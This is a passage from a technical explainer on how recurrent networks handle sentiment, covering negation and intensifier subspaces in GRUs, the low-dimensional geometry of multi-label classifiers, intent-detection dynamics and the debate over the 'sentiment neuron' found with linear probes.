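ΔJ^inp = J^inp(h^mod, 0) − J^inp(h*, 0)

For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured the size of this change by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Most words had small values and a few had very large ones. They counted words with values above 0.1 as modifiers. This threshold was arbitrary, but they report that the results don't depend much on it.

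The method found "not", "never", "very", "definitely" and "overall" without any grammatical information. It also found "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". "Zero" and "two" make sense as modifiers in Yelp reviews, where "stars" often comes next. "Poisoning" and "worst" are harder to explain that way. Both are probably strongly negative in restaurant reviews, and a word that moves the state a long way may change the response to later words simply because F is nonlinear.

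The norm also counts changes that don't affect the prediction, because it covers every word in the vocabulary and every direction in the hidden state, while the logit depends only on the direction w. The size of w·ΔJ^inp would measure more specifically how much a word changes the sentiment of what follows. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also used the same h* throughout, so their analysis doesn't show whether "not" works differently once a review has become very positive or very negative.

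### Modifier barcodes

To see what a modifier does to particular words, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo calculated

barcode(x) = w·ΔJ^inp x

for their 200 probe words, chosen by bag-of-words weight. They call the result a barcode because they plot it as a row of 200 values. Each value is the change in a probe word's immediate score when the modifier comes before it.

The barcode for "the" was close to zero everywhere. The one for "extremely" was positive for positive words and negative for negative words. "Not" had roughly the opposite pattern, with a strong positive change for negative words. A barcode measures how a word changes the response to the next word, so it leaves out any negative score that "not" has of its own. This avoids the problem that makes "not good" an easy test.

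Whether a word's sign is reversed depends on the sum of its score and its barcode value. If "bad" has a score of −1 and a barcode value of 0.6 after "not", it contributes −0.4 in "not bad", so its sign stays negative.

Older sentiment systems handled negation with a fixed rule. According to *Sentiment Analysis*, some flipped the sign of the negated word's value and others shifted the value by a constant. On a scale where "good" is 1 and "awesome" is 2, flipping gives −1 for "not good" and −2 for "not awesome". Subtracting 3 instead gives −2 and −1, so "not awesome" is the milder criticism, which seems closer to how people use the phrase. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo say their results agree with earlier work that favoured an additive effect. But the barcode values varied from word to word, so the GRU did not apply a single constant.

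### One plane for negators and intensifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the states the GRU reached after each modifier and applied principal component analysis. They made the resulting directions orthogonal to the line attractor to separate the modifiers' effects from ordinary valence. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance, so nearly all the modifiers displaced the state within one plane. Earlier plots of the line attractor did not show these displacements because they used the two main directions of the hidden states, and modifiers move the state in other directions.

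Negators were on one side of the plane and intensifiers on the other, so to a first approximation the GRU implements negation as the opposite of emphasis. This explains how the two kinds of word can share so few dimensions. If a displacement in one direction strengthens the effect of the words that follow, a displacement in the opposite direction weakens it, and a large enough one may reverse it.

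The two directions had similar barcodes but different time constants, averaging 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, with some variation between words. About 15% of a displacement along the faster direction remains after five tokens, and 2% after ten. Along the slower direction, about 31% remains after five tokens and 10% after ten. These values suggest that most of a modifier's effect is gone within ten tokens, although Maheswaranathan and Sussillo write that its scope lasts for "tens of tokens".

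"Stars" shows why two speeds might be useful. It had a large barcode value for the faster direction but not for the slower one, and "zero" and "five" displaced the state only along the faster direction. A number usually comes immediately before "stars", so its effect doesn't need to last longer than that. The effect of "not" may have to last several words, as in "not a particularly good meal".

Older systems often treat negation as lasting until the next punctuation mark. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured decay while feeding the GRU padding tokens, so their results don't show whether a comma or full stop would end the effect sooner. It could, since the gates depend on the input. A simple test would be to compare the decay after "not" with and without a full stop.

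### Removing the modifier directions

The evidence so far shows that modifiers change the network's response to later words, but not how much this matters for classification. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured this by removing three modifier directions at every step as the network processed the test reviews, although two directions already accounted for most of the variance.

Accuracy fell as much as it had after shuffling. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect. The evidence that ordinary words kept their effect comes from three short invented reviews. Few other results about sentiment networks combine a specific intervention with such a clear effect on behaviour.

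Random directions are a fairly weak control, however. In a 256-unit state, three random directions contain on average only about 1% of a vector's squared length, so removing them hardly changes the state. A stricter control would remove three other directions along which the state varies as much as it does in the modifier subspace. The invented reviews partly make up for this weakness, because general damage to the state would probably have disrupted the response to ordinary words too.

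If the drop is close to four points, the GRU without its modifier directions does slightly worse than a bag of words. This is plausible because the regression fits the weight of "bad" to all the reviews that contain it, including those that say "not bad". The GRU can give "bad" a more negative score because the modifier corrects it, so removing the modifier's effect leaves the score too extreme.

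### The opening words of a review

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo were surprised to find the learned starting state h₀ far from the line attractor. Its barcode looked like that of an intensifier such as "extremely", with stronger responses to both positive and negative words. h₀ also had a large component along both modifier directions. The GRU therefore gives extra weight to the first few words.

Removing the two modifier directions from h₀ alone lowered accuracy by 0.17% on the test set (68 reviews) and 0.23% on the training set (1,150 reviews). Removing two random directions made no difference. The trained network therefore relies slightly on its starting state, though a network trained without this emphasis might do just as well.

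The last words of a review also count for more, because their temporary effects have no time to fade. The first words count for more because the network responds to words differently at the start of a review, and this extra weight fades at the same rate as the effect of a modifier. Most words in a 175-word review get neither kind of extra weight.

### Adding context to a bag of words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then tried to build the mechanism into a simpler model. They approximated the input Jacobian after a modifier by its value on the line plus a few correction terms:

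J^inp(h^mod, 0) ≈ J^inp(h*, 0) + Σ_p [(h^mod − h*)·m^p] A^p

Here m^p is a modifier direction, and the number in square brackets is how far the state has moved along it. The fixed matrix A^p specifies how that movement changes the response to each word. With one, two and three terms, this formula captured 83%, 96% and 98% of the variation in the Jacobian across the modifiers.

The same idea gives an enlarged bag-of-words model:

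score = b + Σ_t [β(x_t) + c_t β_mod(x_t)]

Each word has its usual weight β and a second weight β_mod, which applies only when a modifier is present. The context c_t is the sum of α·e^(−s/τ) over all earlier modifiers, where s is the number of tokens since the modifier. Each modifier has its own strength α and time constant τ, which the model learns from the labels.

Suppose "bad" has β = −1 and β_mod = −2, and "not" has α = −1 and τ = 4. In "not bad", the context at "bad" is −e^(−1/4) = −0.78, so the word contributes −1 + 1.56 = 0.56. In "not that bad", "bad" comes one token later and contributes only 0.21. If "extremely" has α = 0.5 and the same time constant, "bad" contributes −1.78 in "extremely bad".

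The models used 400 modifiers. The paper describes three β_mod weights per word, one for each term in the approximation, but its printed formula multiplies all three weights by the same number, so they are equivalent to a single weight.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tried models in which the modifiers simply rescale β, and models with special tokens for the beginning and end of a review. The beginning token affects the words after it, and the end token affects the words before it.

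| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With emphasis at both ends, rescaling β | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| With emphasis at both ends and separate weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers, rescaling β | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers and separate weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers, both ends and separate weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
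| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the full model closes about 90% of the gap between the bag of words and the GRU. The version where modifiers only rescale β closes more than half of the gap, and it adds 800 numbers to a model with about 90,000 weights. Separate weights add another 0.64 points. This suggests that "not" does more than multiply every word by the same factor, although part of the gain could come from having many more weights to fit.

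On IMDB, the enlarged model beats the GRU by more than a point but closes only about 60% of the gap to the LSTM, rather than 90%. Either the LSTM uses context in ways the enlarged model doesn't, or it has some other advantage on longer film reviews.

Two models with similar accuracy may also work differently. On a test set of 40,000 Yelp reviews, the full model makes about 1,750 errors and the GRU about 1,660, but the two could be misclassifying mostly different reviews. Counting the errors they share would help test this. Even so, the removal test shows that the GRU depends on its modifier directions, and the enlarged model shows that fading modifiers are enough to produce most of the GRU's advantage on Yelp.

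### Other networks and later evidence

The LSTM and update-gate RNN handled modifiers much as the GRU did, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated the main analyses on the LSTM. The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier subspace. Its response to "awesome" and "awful" hardly changed when they followed "not" or "extremely", which is consistent with shuffling the words making little difference to it.

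Maheswaranathan and Sussillo attribute this to the difficulty of training vanilla RNNs, since the mechanism could in principle work in one. *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, by Sun and Lu (2022), suggests that the design may be partly responsible. They approximate one step of a recurrent network as

h_t ≈ g(x_t) + A(x_t) h_{t−1}

The vector g(x) is the effect of the word x on an empty state, and the matrix A(x) is the recurrent Jacobian at that state with x as the input. For the two-word text "not bad", the final state is g(bad) + A(bad) g(not). The first term depends only on "bad", and the second depends on both words.

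In this description, "bad" acts on the trace left by "not", while Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe "not" as changing the response to "bad". Both describe the same interaction, since the extra term depends on the old state and the new word together.

Sun and Lu trained networks on phrases and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and applied the readout to the phrase term for 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives. In the GRU and LSTM, the phrase term for "not" plus an adjective usually had the opposite sign to the adjective's own score. The score of the whole phrase doesn't necessarily change sign, because the adjective's own term is still in the sum.

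Sun and Lu also built models that contain only these terms and trained them from scratch. The GRU version matched an ordinary GRU on the treebank, with 85.3% against 84.9%. The vanilla RNN version failed on "not" before negative adjectives. They think its matrix A(x) is too limited, because a word in a vanilla RNN can only scale down the rows of one fixed matrix, whereas in a GRU it also controls the gates. A model with a slightly more flexible matrix did better. The two-unit example shows that scaling alone can reverse a word's sentiment, but only with a suitable balance of positive and negative paths, which may be hard to find in training.

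When Sun and Lu used labels with five degrees of sentiment, all the models they tested did substantially worse on the intensifier "very" than on the negation word "not". They suggest that this was because "not" appeared more often in the training data (4,601 times, compared with 1,729 for "very"). After they trained the models on the average of the states at all steps, "very" usually strengthened an adjective and "not" usually weakened it.

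Murdoch and colleagues found evidence of negation in an LSTM two years before the Yelp study, using contextual decomposition. They took the score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" and subtracted the separate scores of the negator and the words it negates. The remainder, which is the interaction between them, clearly distinguished negations that make a phrase positive from those that make it negative, and it was large compared with other interactions in the network. The two studies used quite different methods, and both found that gated networks do more than add a negative score for "not".

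### Double negatives, contrast and irony

The enlarged bag of words cannot handle double negation. If two negators come before "good", their effects on c_t add up, so the word becomes more negative when it should become positive again. A GRU doesn't have this limitation because its response to the second "not" can depend on the first. But Maheswaranathan and Sussillo prevented a second "not" from appearing within four words of the first in their toy language, and they always measured modifiers in the Yelp network starting from the line, so their results don't show what happens after two negators. Computing the barcode for "not" from the state just after another "not" would test this directly.

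When clauses contrast, the network may need to discount praise it has already stored, as the word "but" should make it do in "the food was great, but I will never go back". A modifier can't do this by itself, because it changes the network's response to later words but not its position on the line. "Although" comes before the clause it weakens, but that clause may outlast the modifier's effect. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) plotted the units of neural models on such concessive clauses, as well as on negation and intensification. The Yelp study has no comparable analysis.

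Irony also often requires a network to revise its reading of an earlier word. In "great, another cold pizza", a network reading from left to right reaches "great" before anything indicates that the word is ironic. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo predict that a network reading from right to left would develop backward modifiers, such as the "-less" in "soulless". Such a network would also read "cold pizza" before "great", but recognising the irony would still take more than a fixed list of modifiers.

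Some negations don't reverse a sentence's sentiment, as might be the case in "I could not stop eating". *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality* (2023) describes a collection of sentences, compiled by Barnes and colleagues, that were difficult for three leading sentiment classifiers. Such irrelevant negations were a recurring problem, as were idioms, comparisons and sentences that mix praise with criticism.

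High accuracy on ordinary reviews can hide failures to handle negation. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that negation is rarer in many language benchmarks than in natural text and often doesn't affect the correct answer. Models do much worse on datasets that focus on negation. The problem persists in far larger networks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent large language models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, for instance answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

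## When the network stores more than one number

The immediate and lasting scores put every word on a single scale, which suits a network that stores its running estimate along a line. But the networks behind those scores were trained with only two labels, so the single scale might come from the labels rather than from sentiment itself. Aitken and colleagues trained similar networks on star ratings, news topics and emotions, and found that storing the estimate along a line was a special case.

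A network with N labels has one readout vector and one logit for each label:

y_i = w_i·h + b_i

When exactly one label is correct, the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by dividing each e^(y_i) by the sum of them all. The network predicts the label with the highest logit.

### Star ratings

Aitken and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate RNNs to predict the star ratings of Yelp and Amazon reviews. They used equal numbers of reviews with each rating and also made a three-label version of the data by keeping only reviews with one, three or five stars.

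On Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, two dimensions held more than 98% of the variance in the hidden states. The fixed points also lay roughly on a plane, and the state's position on it almost entirely determined the predicted rating. The variance figure alone doesn't rule out a line, since one dimension could hold nearly all of the 98%. The eigenvalues are better evidence for a plane, because two modes had time constants comparable to the length of a review and both moved the state within the plane, while all the others faded much faster.

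Different words moved the state in different directions on the plane. Repeating "poor" several times did not have the same effect as "horrible", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. Aitken and colleagues describe the two dimensions as roughly sentiment (good or bad) and intensity (strong or neutral).

To test this description, they generated artificial reviews from six words, each with a sentiment score and an intensity score:

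| Word | Sentiment | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| awesome | 2 | 1 |
| good | 1 | −0.5 |
| okay | 0 | −2 |
| bad | −1 | −0.5 |
| awful | −2 | 1 |
| neutral | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up over the review. If total intensity is negative and larger in magnitude than total sentiment, the review gets three stars. Otherwise, the sign of total sentiment determines whether the rating is high or low, and negative total intensity makes it milder (two or four stars). A review containing only "awful" gets one star. One that repeats "bad" n times has total sentiment −n and total intensity −n/2, so it gets two stars however large n is.

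Networks trained on these reviews closely resembled the Yelp and Amazon networks, with readout vectors that fanned out across a plane from one star to five. Aitken and colleagues also tried a version in which "good" was worth 1, "bad" was worth −1 and the total alone decided the rating. With three labels, most of the fixed points lay along a curve, and a word's effect depended strongly on the network's current state. They concluded that tracking sentiment alone does not reproduce the behaviour of networks trained on real ratings.

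The curve probably bends because the readouts in these artificial experiments had no constant b. On a straight line through the origin, every logit is proportional to the position along the line, so the middle label can never have the highest logit. With five labels, the fixed points were much closer to a plane, even though the labels depended on a single score. A plane of fixed points therefore does not by itself show that a network tracks two properties of words. The fact that "horrible", "poor" and "okay" move the state in different directions is more specific evidence.

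A plane also changes how a researcher should score words. With two slow modes, the lasting effect of a word x on the logit for label i is approximately

w_i·(r₁ l₁^T + r₂ l₂^T) J^inp x

Each word now has five lasting scores, one per rating, and only the differences between them affect the prediction. Calling the first mode "sentiment" and the second "intensity" would be risky because, if their eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change to the network can rotate the two eigenvectors within the plane, so that each mixes both properties. Such a change has much less effect on the sum in the brackets.

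### Topics and the missing dimension

The news networks classified short article descriptions as world, sports or business. Their states filled a rough triangle, with one readout vector pointing towards each corner. Most words hardly moved the state, but "football" pushed it strongly towards the sports corner, much as "great" pushes a sentiment network's state towards praise.

Three labels produced two dimensions because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Suppose a network counts the evidence for each topic and uses the counts as logits. The counts (5, 3, 1) and (7, 5, 3) give the same probabilities, since adding 2 to every logit multiplies every e^(y_i) by the same factor. Subtracting the average turns both into (2, 0, −2). After this subtraction, the three numbers always add up to zero, so any two determine the third.

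N exclusive labels require at most N − 1 numbers. If the labels are equally distinct, the states form a regular simplex, which is a line segment for two labels, an equilateral triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. The readout vectors are 120° apart for three labels and about 109.5° apart for four. Aitken and colleagues confirmed the pattern on artificial data with up to ten labels, where N − 1 dimensions held more than 95% of the variance. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports the same equal angles between classes in deep classifiers in general, so they are not specific to recurrent networks.

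Binary sentiment is the case N = 2. A network that chooses between two exclusive labels needs to store only one number, whether the labels are "positive" and "negative" or "sports" and "business". The line attractor is therefore weak evidence that sentiment itself has one dimension.

Aitken and colleagues contrast five mutually exclusive labels with no order, which form a four-dimensional simplex, with five star ratings, which lie in a two-dimensional plane because they are ordered. The three-star networks don't show this reduction because three labels take up at most two dimensions, even without an order.

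The training objective may matter too. The softmax treats star ratings as separate labels with no built-in order. Ordinal regression instead places thresholds along a single scale. According to *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026), earlier theoretical work proved that this method brings the class averages onto one line, in order of rank. A recurrent network trained this way on the same reviews might have no intensity dimension.

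### Emotions that can occur together

In GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled from a set of 27 emotions, a comment can have several labels at once. A network for this task makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each emotion, so the sum of the logits matters as well as the differences between them. For two emotions, logits of (5, 5) mean that the network predicts both, and logits of (−5, −5) mean that it predicts neither.

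Aitken and colleagues kept only the labels "admiration" and "approval" and resampled the comments so that all four combinations, with or without each label, were equally common. The network developed a two-dimensional set of fixed points with two slow modes. Two mutually exclusive labels would have given a line. In an artificial version of the task, the fixed points formed a square, and words for one label moved the state at right angles to words for the other. With three independent labels, the fixed points formed a cube.

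Admiration and approval are both positive, so a scale from negative to positive would put them at the same end. The network had to distinguish them because they had separate labels.

With "annoyance" as a third label, the real comments produced a roughly two-dimensional set instead of a cube. Aitken and colleagues suspect that the cause was imbalance in the data, since very few comments had more than one of the labels. That would make the labels almost mutually exclusive, and three mutually exclusive labels need only two dimensions.

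### Predicting the shape from word counts

The number of labels sets the maximum number of dimensions, but it doesn't explain why five-star ratings use two instead of four. To explain this, Aitken and colleagues used latent semantic analysis, a method from information retrieval. It starts with a table of how often each word occurs under each label, then looks for a few patterns that can reproduce the whole table when added together in different amounts.

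The table below uses invented counts from equal amounts of text with each rating.

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Sentiment | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horrible | 36 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 12 | −6 | 2 |
| poor | 22 | 27 | 26 | 19 | 6 | −4 | −3 |
| okay | 10 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| good | 6 | 19 | 26 | 27 | 22 | 4 | −3 |
| amazing | 12 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 36 | 6 | 2 |
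| table | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Every word has an average count of 20. Subtracting it removes the word's overall frequency and leaves its relative evidence for each rating. For "horrible", this is (16, 4, −4, −8, −8). All six rows are then combinations of just two patterns:

sentiment = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2)

intensity = (2, −1, −2, −1, 2)

The first pattern, sentiment, rises steadily with the rating, and the second, intensity, contrasts extreme ratings with middling ones. "Horrible" is −6 times the first pattern plus 2 times the second. A singular value decomposition, the standard calculation in latent semantic analysis, finds both patterns without either being specified in advance. Sentiment accounts for 59% of the variation in this example and intensity for the other 41%.

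The patterns also give each rating a position on a plane. From one star to five, the positions are (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (0, −2), (1, −1) and (2, 2). The ratings are arranged in order around the origin, like the readout vectors of the trained networks. In the real review data, two patterns explained more than 95% of the variation.

The invented counts also show why several uses of "poor" are not equivalent to one "horrible". Suppose all ratings are equally common and each word is independent evidence. After one "poor", two stars is the most likely rating, at 27%, and one star has a probability of 22%. After four, two stars rises to 39% and one star falls to 17%, so repeating a mild criticism makes a mildly critical rating more certain. On a single scale, four uses of "poor" would add up to −16, much more negative than the −6 of one "horrible".

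With three topics, subtracting the average from each row of a similar table might leave (20, −10, −10) for "football". A typical word from each of the other two topics would have the same numbers in a different order. These three rows add up to zero, so two equally important patterns can reproduce them all, and the topics form an equilateral triangle. With two labels, subtracting the average always leaves (d, −d), so one pattern is enough for any vocabulary.

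The shape in the hidden state therefore depends on the labels and on how often each word appears under each label in the training texts. "Sentiment" and "intensity" are names for patterns in these counts. A word such as "however" could get a low intensity score just because people use it in mixed reviews, and anyone who claims that the network represents what words mean has to allow for this.

### How regularization flattens the shape

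The shape depends on how strongly training penalises large weights, as well as on word counts. Aitken and colleagues added λ‖θ‖² to the training loss, where θ contains all the network's parameters, and varied λ.

As λ increased, accuracy on the star ratings fell gradually except for a few sudden drops. The first drop came when the plane collapsed to a line, and the second when the line collapsed to a point. After the first collapse, the network tracked a single valence score with one slow mode, much like a binary sentiment network, and different sections of the line corresponded to different ratings. After the second, no mode lasted as long as a typical review. Aitken and colleagues could not explain how these networks still did better than chance.

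So the same reviews and labels can produce a plane or a line. The order of collapse makes sense if the penalty removes the pattern that improves the predictions least. In the invented table, that pattern would probably be intensity.

With a weaker penalty than in the main experiments, the states spread into more than two dimensions. These networks did better than a bag-of-words model, and shuffling the words lowered their accuracy, so they used context. The ability to use context was the first to disappear as the penalty increased. The top two dimensions still nearly separated the ratings, which suggests that context processing builds on the plane much as the modifier directions build on the line in a binary network.

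A strong penalty also flattened the tetrahedron for four news topics into a square. The square has three possible arrangements, depending on which topic is opposite sports. In 30 training runs, business was opposite sports 26 times, science and technology 4 times, and world news never. This fits the weights of a bag-of-words model, in which evidence for sports had a correlation of −0.81 with evidence for business and −0.61 with evidence for science and technology, while most other pairs were only weakly correlated. This is some of the best evidence that word statistics shape the hidden state, because the correlations match the arrangement of the topics as well as the number of dimensions.

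The shape also depended somewhat on the architecture. Under the same ordinary training, the update-gate RNN seemed to learn a square for the four topics every time, while the GRU and LSTM learned a tetrahedron.

### Seven intents

Later work on intent detection, the task of identifying what a user wants from a short request, complicates this account. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* and its extended version, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, use 14,484 voice-assistant requests. Each request has one of seven intents, such as playing music or checking the weather, and the intents are about equally common.

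In one comparison of networks with seven exclusive intent labels, four dimensions held 95% of the variance in the GRU and vanilla RNN, and five did in the LSTM, although seven such labels should give six dimensions. The number varied with the sizes of the embedding and hidden layers, and was often below six without any loss of accuracy. In a regular simplex with six equally important dimensions, five would hold only 83% of the variance, so the intents can't have been equally distinct in the hidden state.

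This qualifies the N − 1 rule but doesn't contradict the account based on word counts. Some intents probably share much of their vocabulary, which would reduce the number of patterns in the counts, just as the order of the star ratings does. Regularization can't explain the result, since the researchers used none on these requests. The small size of the networks may also have reduced the number of dimensions. They had 10 to 20 hidden units, while the networks that Aitken and colleagues trained on real text had 256 or more.

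The fixed points were more surprising. The search found a small number of separate points, including many saddles:

| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla RNN, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The states at the end of the requests formed seven clusters, one per intent, and each readout vector pointed almost directly at its own cluster. The 16-unit GRU thus distinguished seven intents with three stable points. If it received a long run of zeros after a request, its state would presumably settle at one of these points, which are too few to keep seven intents apart. This doesn't matter in practice because requests are short and the network makes its prediction immediately after the last word. Reviews in the five-star Yelp data average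 143 words and require a much longer memory.

Isolated fixed points don't rule out a slow, continuous surface either. Aitken and colleagues could not tell whether their triangles and planes contained any exact fixed points. In a GRU trained on three news topics, every state in the triangle moved by less than about 0.003 per token, and states near the corners moved more slowly. The broken rings that Ságodi and colleagues studied kept only isolated fixed points. For a network trained to make decisions that depend on context, *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) similarly reports a slow curve with two stable points and one unstable point where earlier researchers had identified a line attractor.

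In the 10-unit GRU, a saddle separated each pair of stable points, as it would if a continuous surface had broken up in this way. But a network that quickly settles at one stable point could have the same arrangement. The eigenvalues at the saddles would distinguish the two cases. A displacement along an unstable direction takes about 700 tokens to double if the eigenvalue is 1.001, but fewer than two if it is 1.5. The published tables list the number of fixed points and their distances from the origin, but not these time constants.

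The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task develop the same fixed-point structure even when their weights differ. The intent networks had between three and five stable points for one task, so the claim holds for them only if networks with different numbers of stable points can count as having the same structure.

The extended intent study also trained a GRU on requests for flight information, where 74% of the examples had the single intent "flight". Nine dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance for the 16 intents tested. Common intents formed distinct clusters, but most rare ones merged into a single dense region. The network identified "flight", which had 3,666 training examples, almost perfectly, but never correctly identified "meal", which had six. *Bias in Intent Detection* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo,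 2025) proposes using such differences in clustering and readout alignment to measure bias.

A sentiment network could have the same problem if one rating were rare in its training data. Aitken and colleagues used balanced sets, which prevented this. A latent semantic analysis of the requests would show whether the missing dimensions were already missing from the word counts or were lost in the small networks, but neither of the two studies of intent geometry reports one.

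## Trained probes and the sentiment neuron

A trained probe is a classifier fitted to a network's hidden states to test whether they encode some property of the text. Each sentiment network in the previous sections already has a readout, which is a linear classifier fitted to the labels. A linear probe trained on the same final states and labels should do about as well as the readout and add little information.

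A network trained only to predict text outputs probabilities for the next character or word, not a sentiment score. If its hidden states encode sentiment, researchers have to find out where, and they usually start with a probe.

### Fitting a probe

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights, so that fitting the probe can't change what the network stores.
2. Run the network on labelled texts and record one vector h for each text, usually the final state or the average of the states at all steps.
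3. Fit a logistic regression to some of these vectors, using a separate part of the data to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights.
4. Measure the accuracy on texts that played no part in the fitting.

The probe's score is v·h + c, which has the same form as the logit, with v in place of w. But nothing in the network depends on v, so a probe's accuracy shows only that sentiment can be decoded from the state.

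### A unit that tracks sentiment

The best-known probe of this kind comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (nearly always one character in English text) of Amazon product reviews. In a multiplicative LSTM, each input can have its own recurrent transition. Training took about a month and made one pass through 82 million reviews, without sentiment labels.

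The researchers then recorded the memory cell at the end of each labelled text, applied tanh to keep the values between −1 and 1, and fitted a logistic regression. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the regression classified 91.8% of sentences correctly, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system, an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a summary of the same work, 11 labelled sentences were enough to match a convolutional network trained on all 6,920, and 232 were enough to match the ensemble.

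Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron because they trained their probe with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The fitted probe used surprisingly few units, and one unit's contribution stood out. The distribution of its values at the end of IMDB reviews had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. On the standard IMDB test set of 25,000 reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, and a probe with all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

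Choosing one unit out of 4,096 after seeing the results is unlikely to mislead here. If no unit were related to sentiment, the best one would still get only about 51% of 25,000 reviews right by chance.

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the network stores sentiment so neatly. They suggest that a reviewer's attitude helps predict the rest of the review, and that an LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately, may favour keeping a quantity in one unit instead of spreading it over many. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) similarly reports that two units of an LSTM carry a subject's grammatical number across the intervening words to its verb.

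The unit follows the sentiment of the passage the network is reading, so its value can change many times within a review. In an example from OpenAI, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the unit moves in the negative direction after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" has no sentiment. An immediate score for "lost" would leave out the larger part of this change. The score would also be hard to define, because a network that reads characters takes four steps to read the word.

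### Setting the unit during generation

A character-level language model generates text by repeatedly sampling a character from its predicted probabilities and taking that character as its next input. Radford and colleagues did this while holding the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 at every step and letting the rest of the network run as usual. With the unit at 1, the network generated reviews such as one that begins "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it generated complaints such as "A waste of time and money."

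This is better evidence than decoding, but it is still limited. The paper prints five random samples for each setting and gives no success rate. Some of the negative samples include praise, and one opens with "Great little item". The researchers suggest this is because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The same imbalance makes the positive samples less informative, since the network would probably write mostly favourable reviews without any intervention.

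A stronger version of the experiment would generate perhaps a thousand reviews at each setting, have people rate them without knowing the setting, and repeat the procedure with other units. It would also use values that the unit takes in real reviews. Holding the unit at an extreme throughout may put the network into states it never otherwise reaches, so the experiment shows that the unit can steer the text but not how much the network normally relies on it. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) nevertheless puts the method to practical use, producing fake reviews with a chosen sentiment.

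### Removing the unit from the probe

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, disputed the importance of the sentiment neuron. Using the network's published weights, they fitted logistic regressions with all the units, with every unit except the sentiment neuron, and with the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives test accuracies on four datasets: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, customer reviews of products, and IMDB.

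| Units available to the probe | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the sentiment neuron, accuracy falls by at most 0.66 points, and on the treebank it rises slightly. The unit alone comes close to the full probe on IMDB but is about three points behind on the other collections. (Donnelly and Roegiest made their own random splits of the data, so their IMDB figures differ a little from the original ones.)

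They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and used the treebank to train a probe on each. Most of these probes did better than the sentiment neuron alone. A random set of 100 has a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment neuron, so the result can't depend on that neuron.

The average of many poor indicators can be more accurate than one good indicator. Suppose a text's sentiment is +1 or −1. One unit holds this number plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, and 100 other units each hold it plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 6. The sign of the good unit is correct 92% of the time, and the sign of any one of the others only 57%. But averaging the 100 poor units reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.6, so the sign of their average is correct 95% of the time.

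In this example, combining the good unit with the others would raise accuracy to almost 99%. In the real network, adding the sentiment neuron to the other 4,095 units improves the probe's accuracy by less than a percentage point. The neuron and the other units must therefore contain much the same information and lead to errors on many of the same reviews.

### Sufficient, necessary and used

The two papers appear to contradict each other mainly because "the network stores sentiment in one unit" can mean several things, each of which needs its own experiment.

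| Claim about the sentiment neuron | Experiment that tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It is sufficient for decoding sentiment | Fit a threshold to this unit alone | Nearly true on IMDB, less so on short texts |
| It is necessary for decoding sentiment | Remove it from the probe's inputs and refit | False |
| It can influence generated text | Overwrite it while the network writes | Supported by ten printed samples |
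| The network needs it to write a consistent review | Hold it at a neutral value while the network writes | Neither paper reports this |

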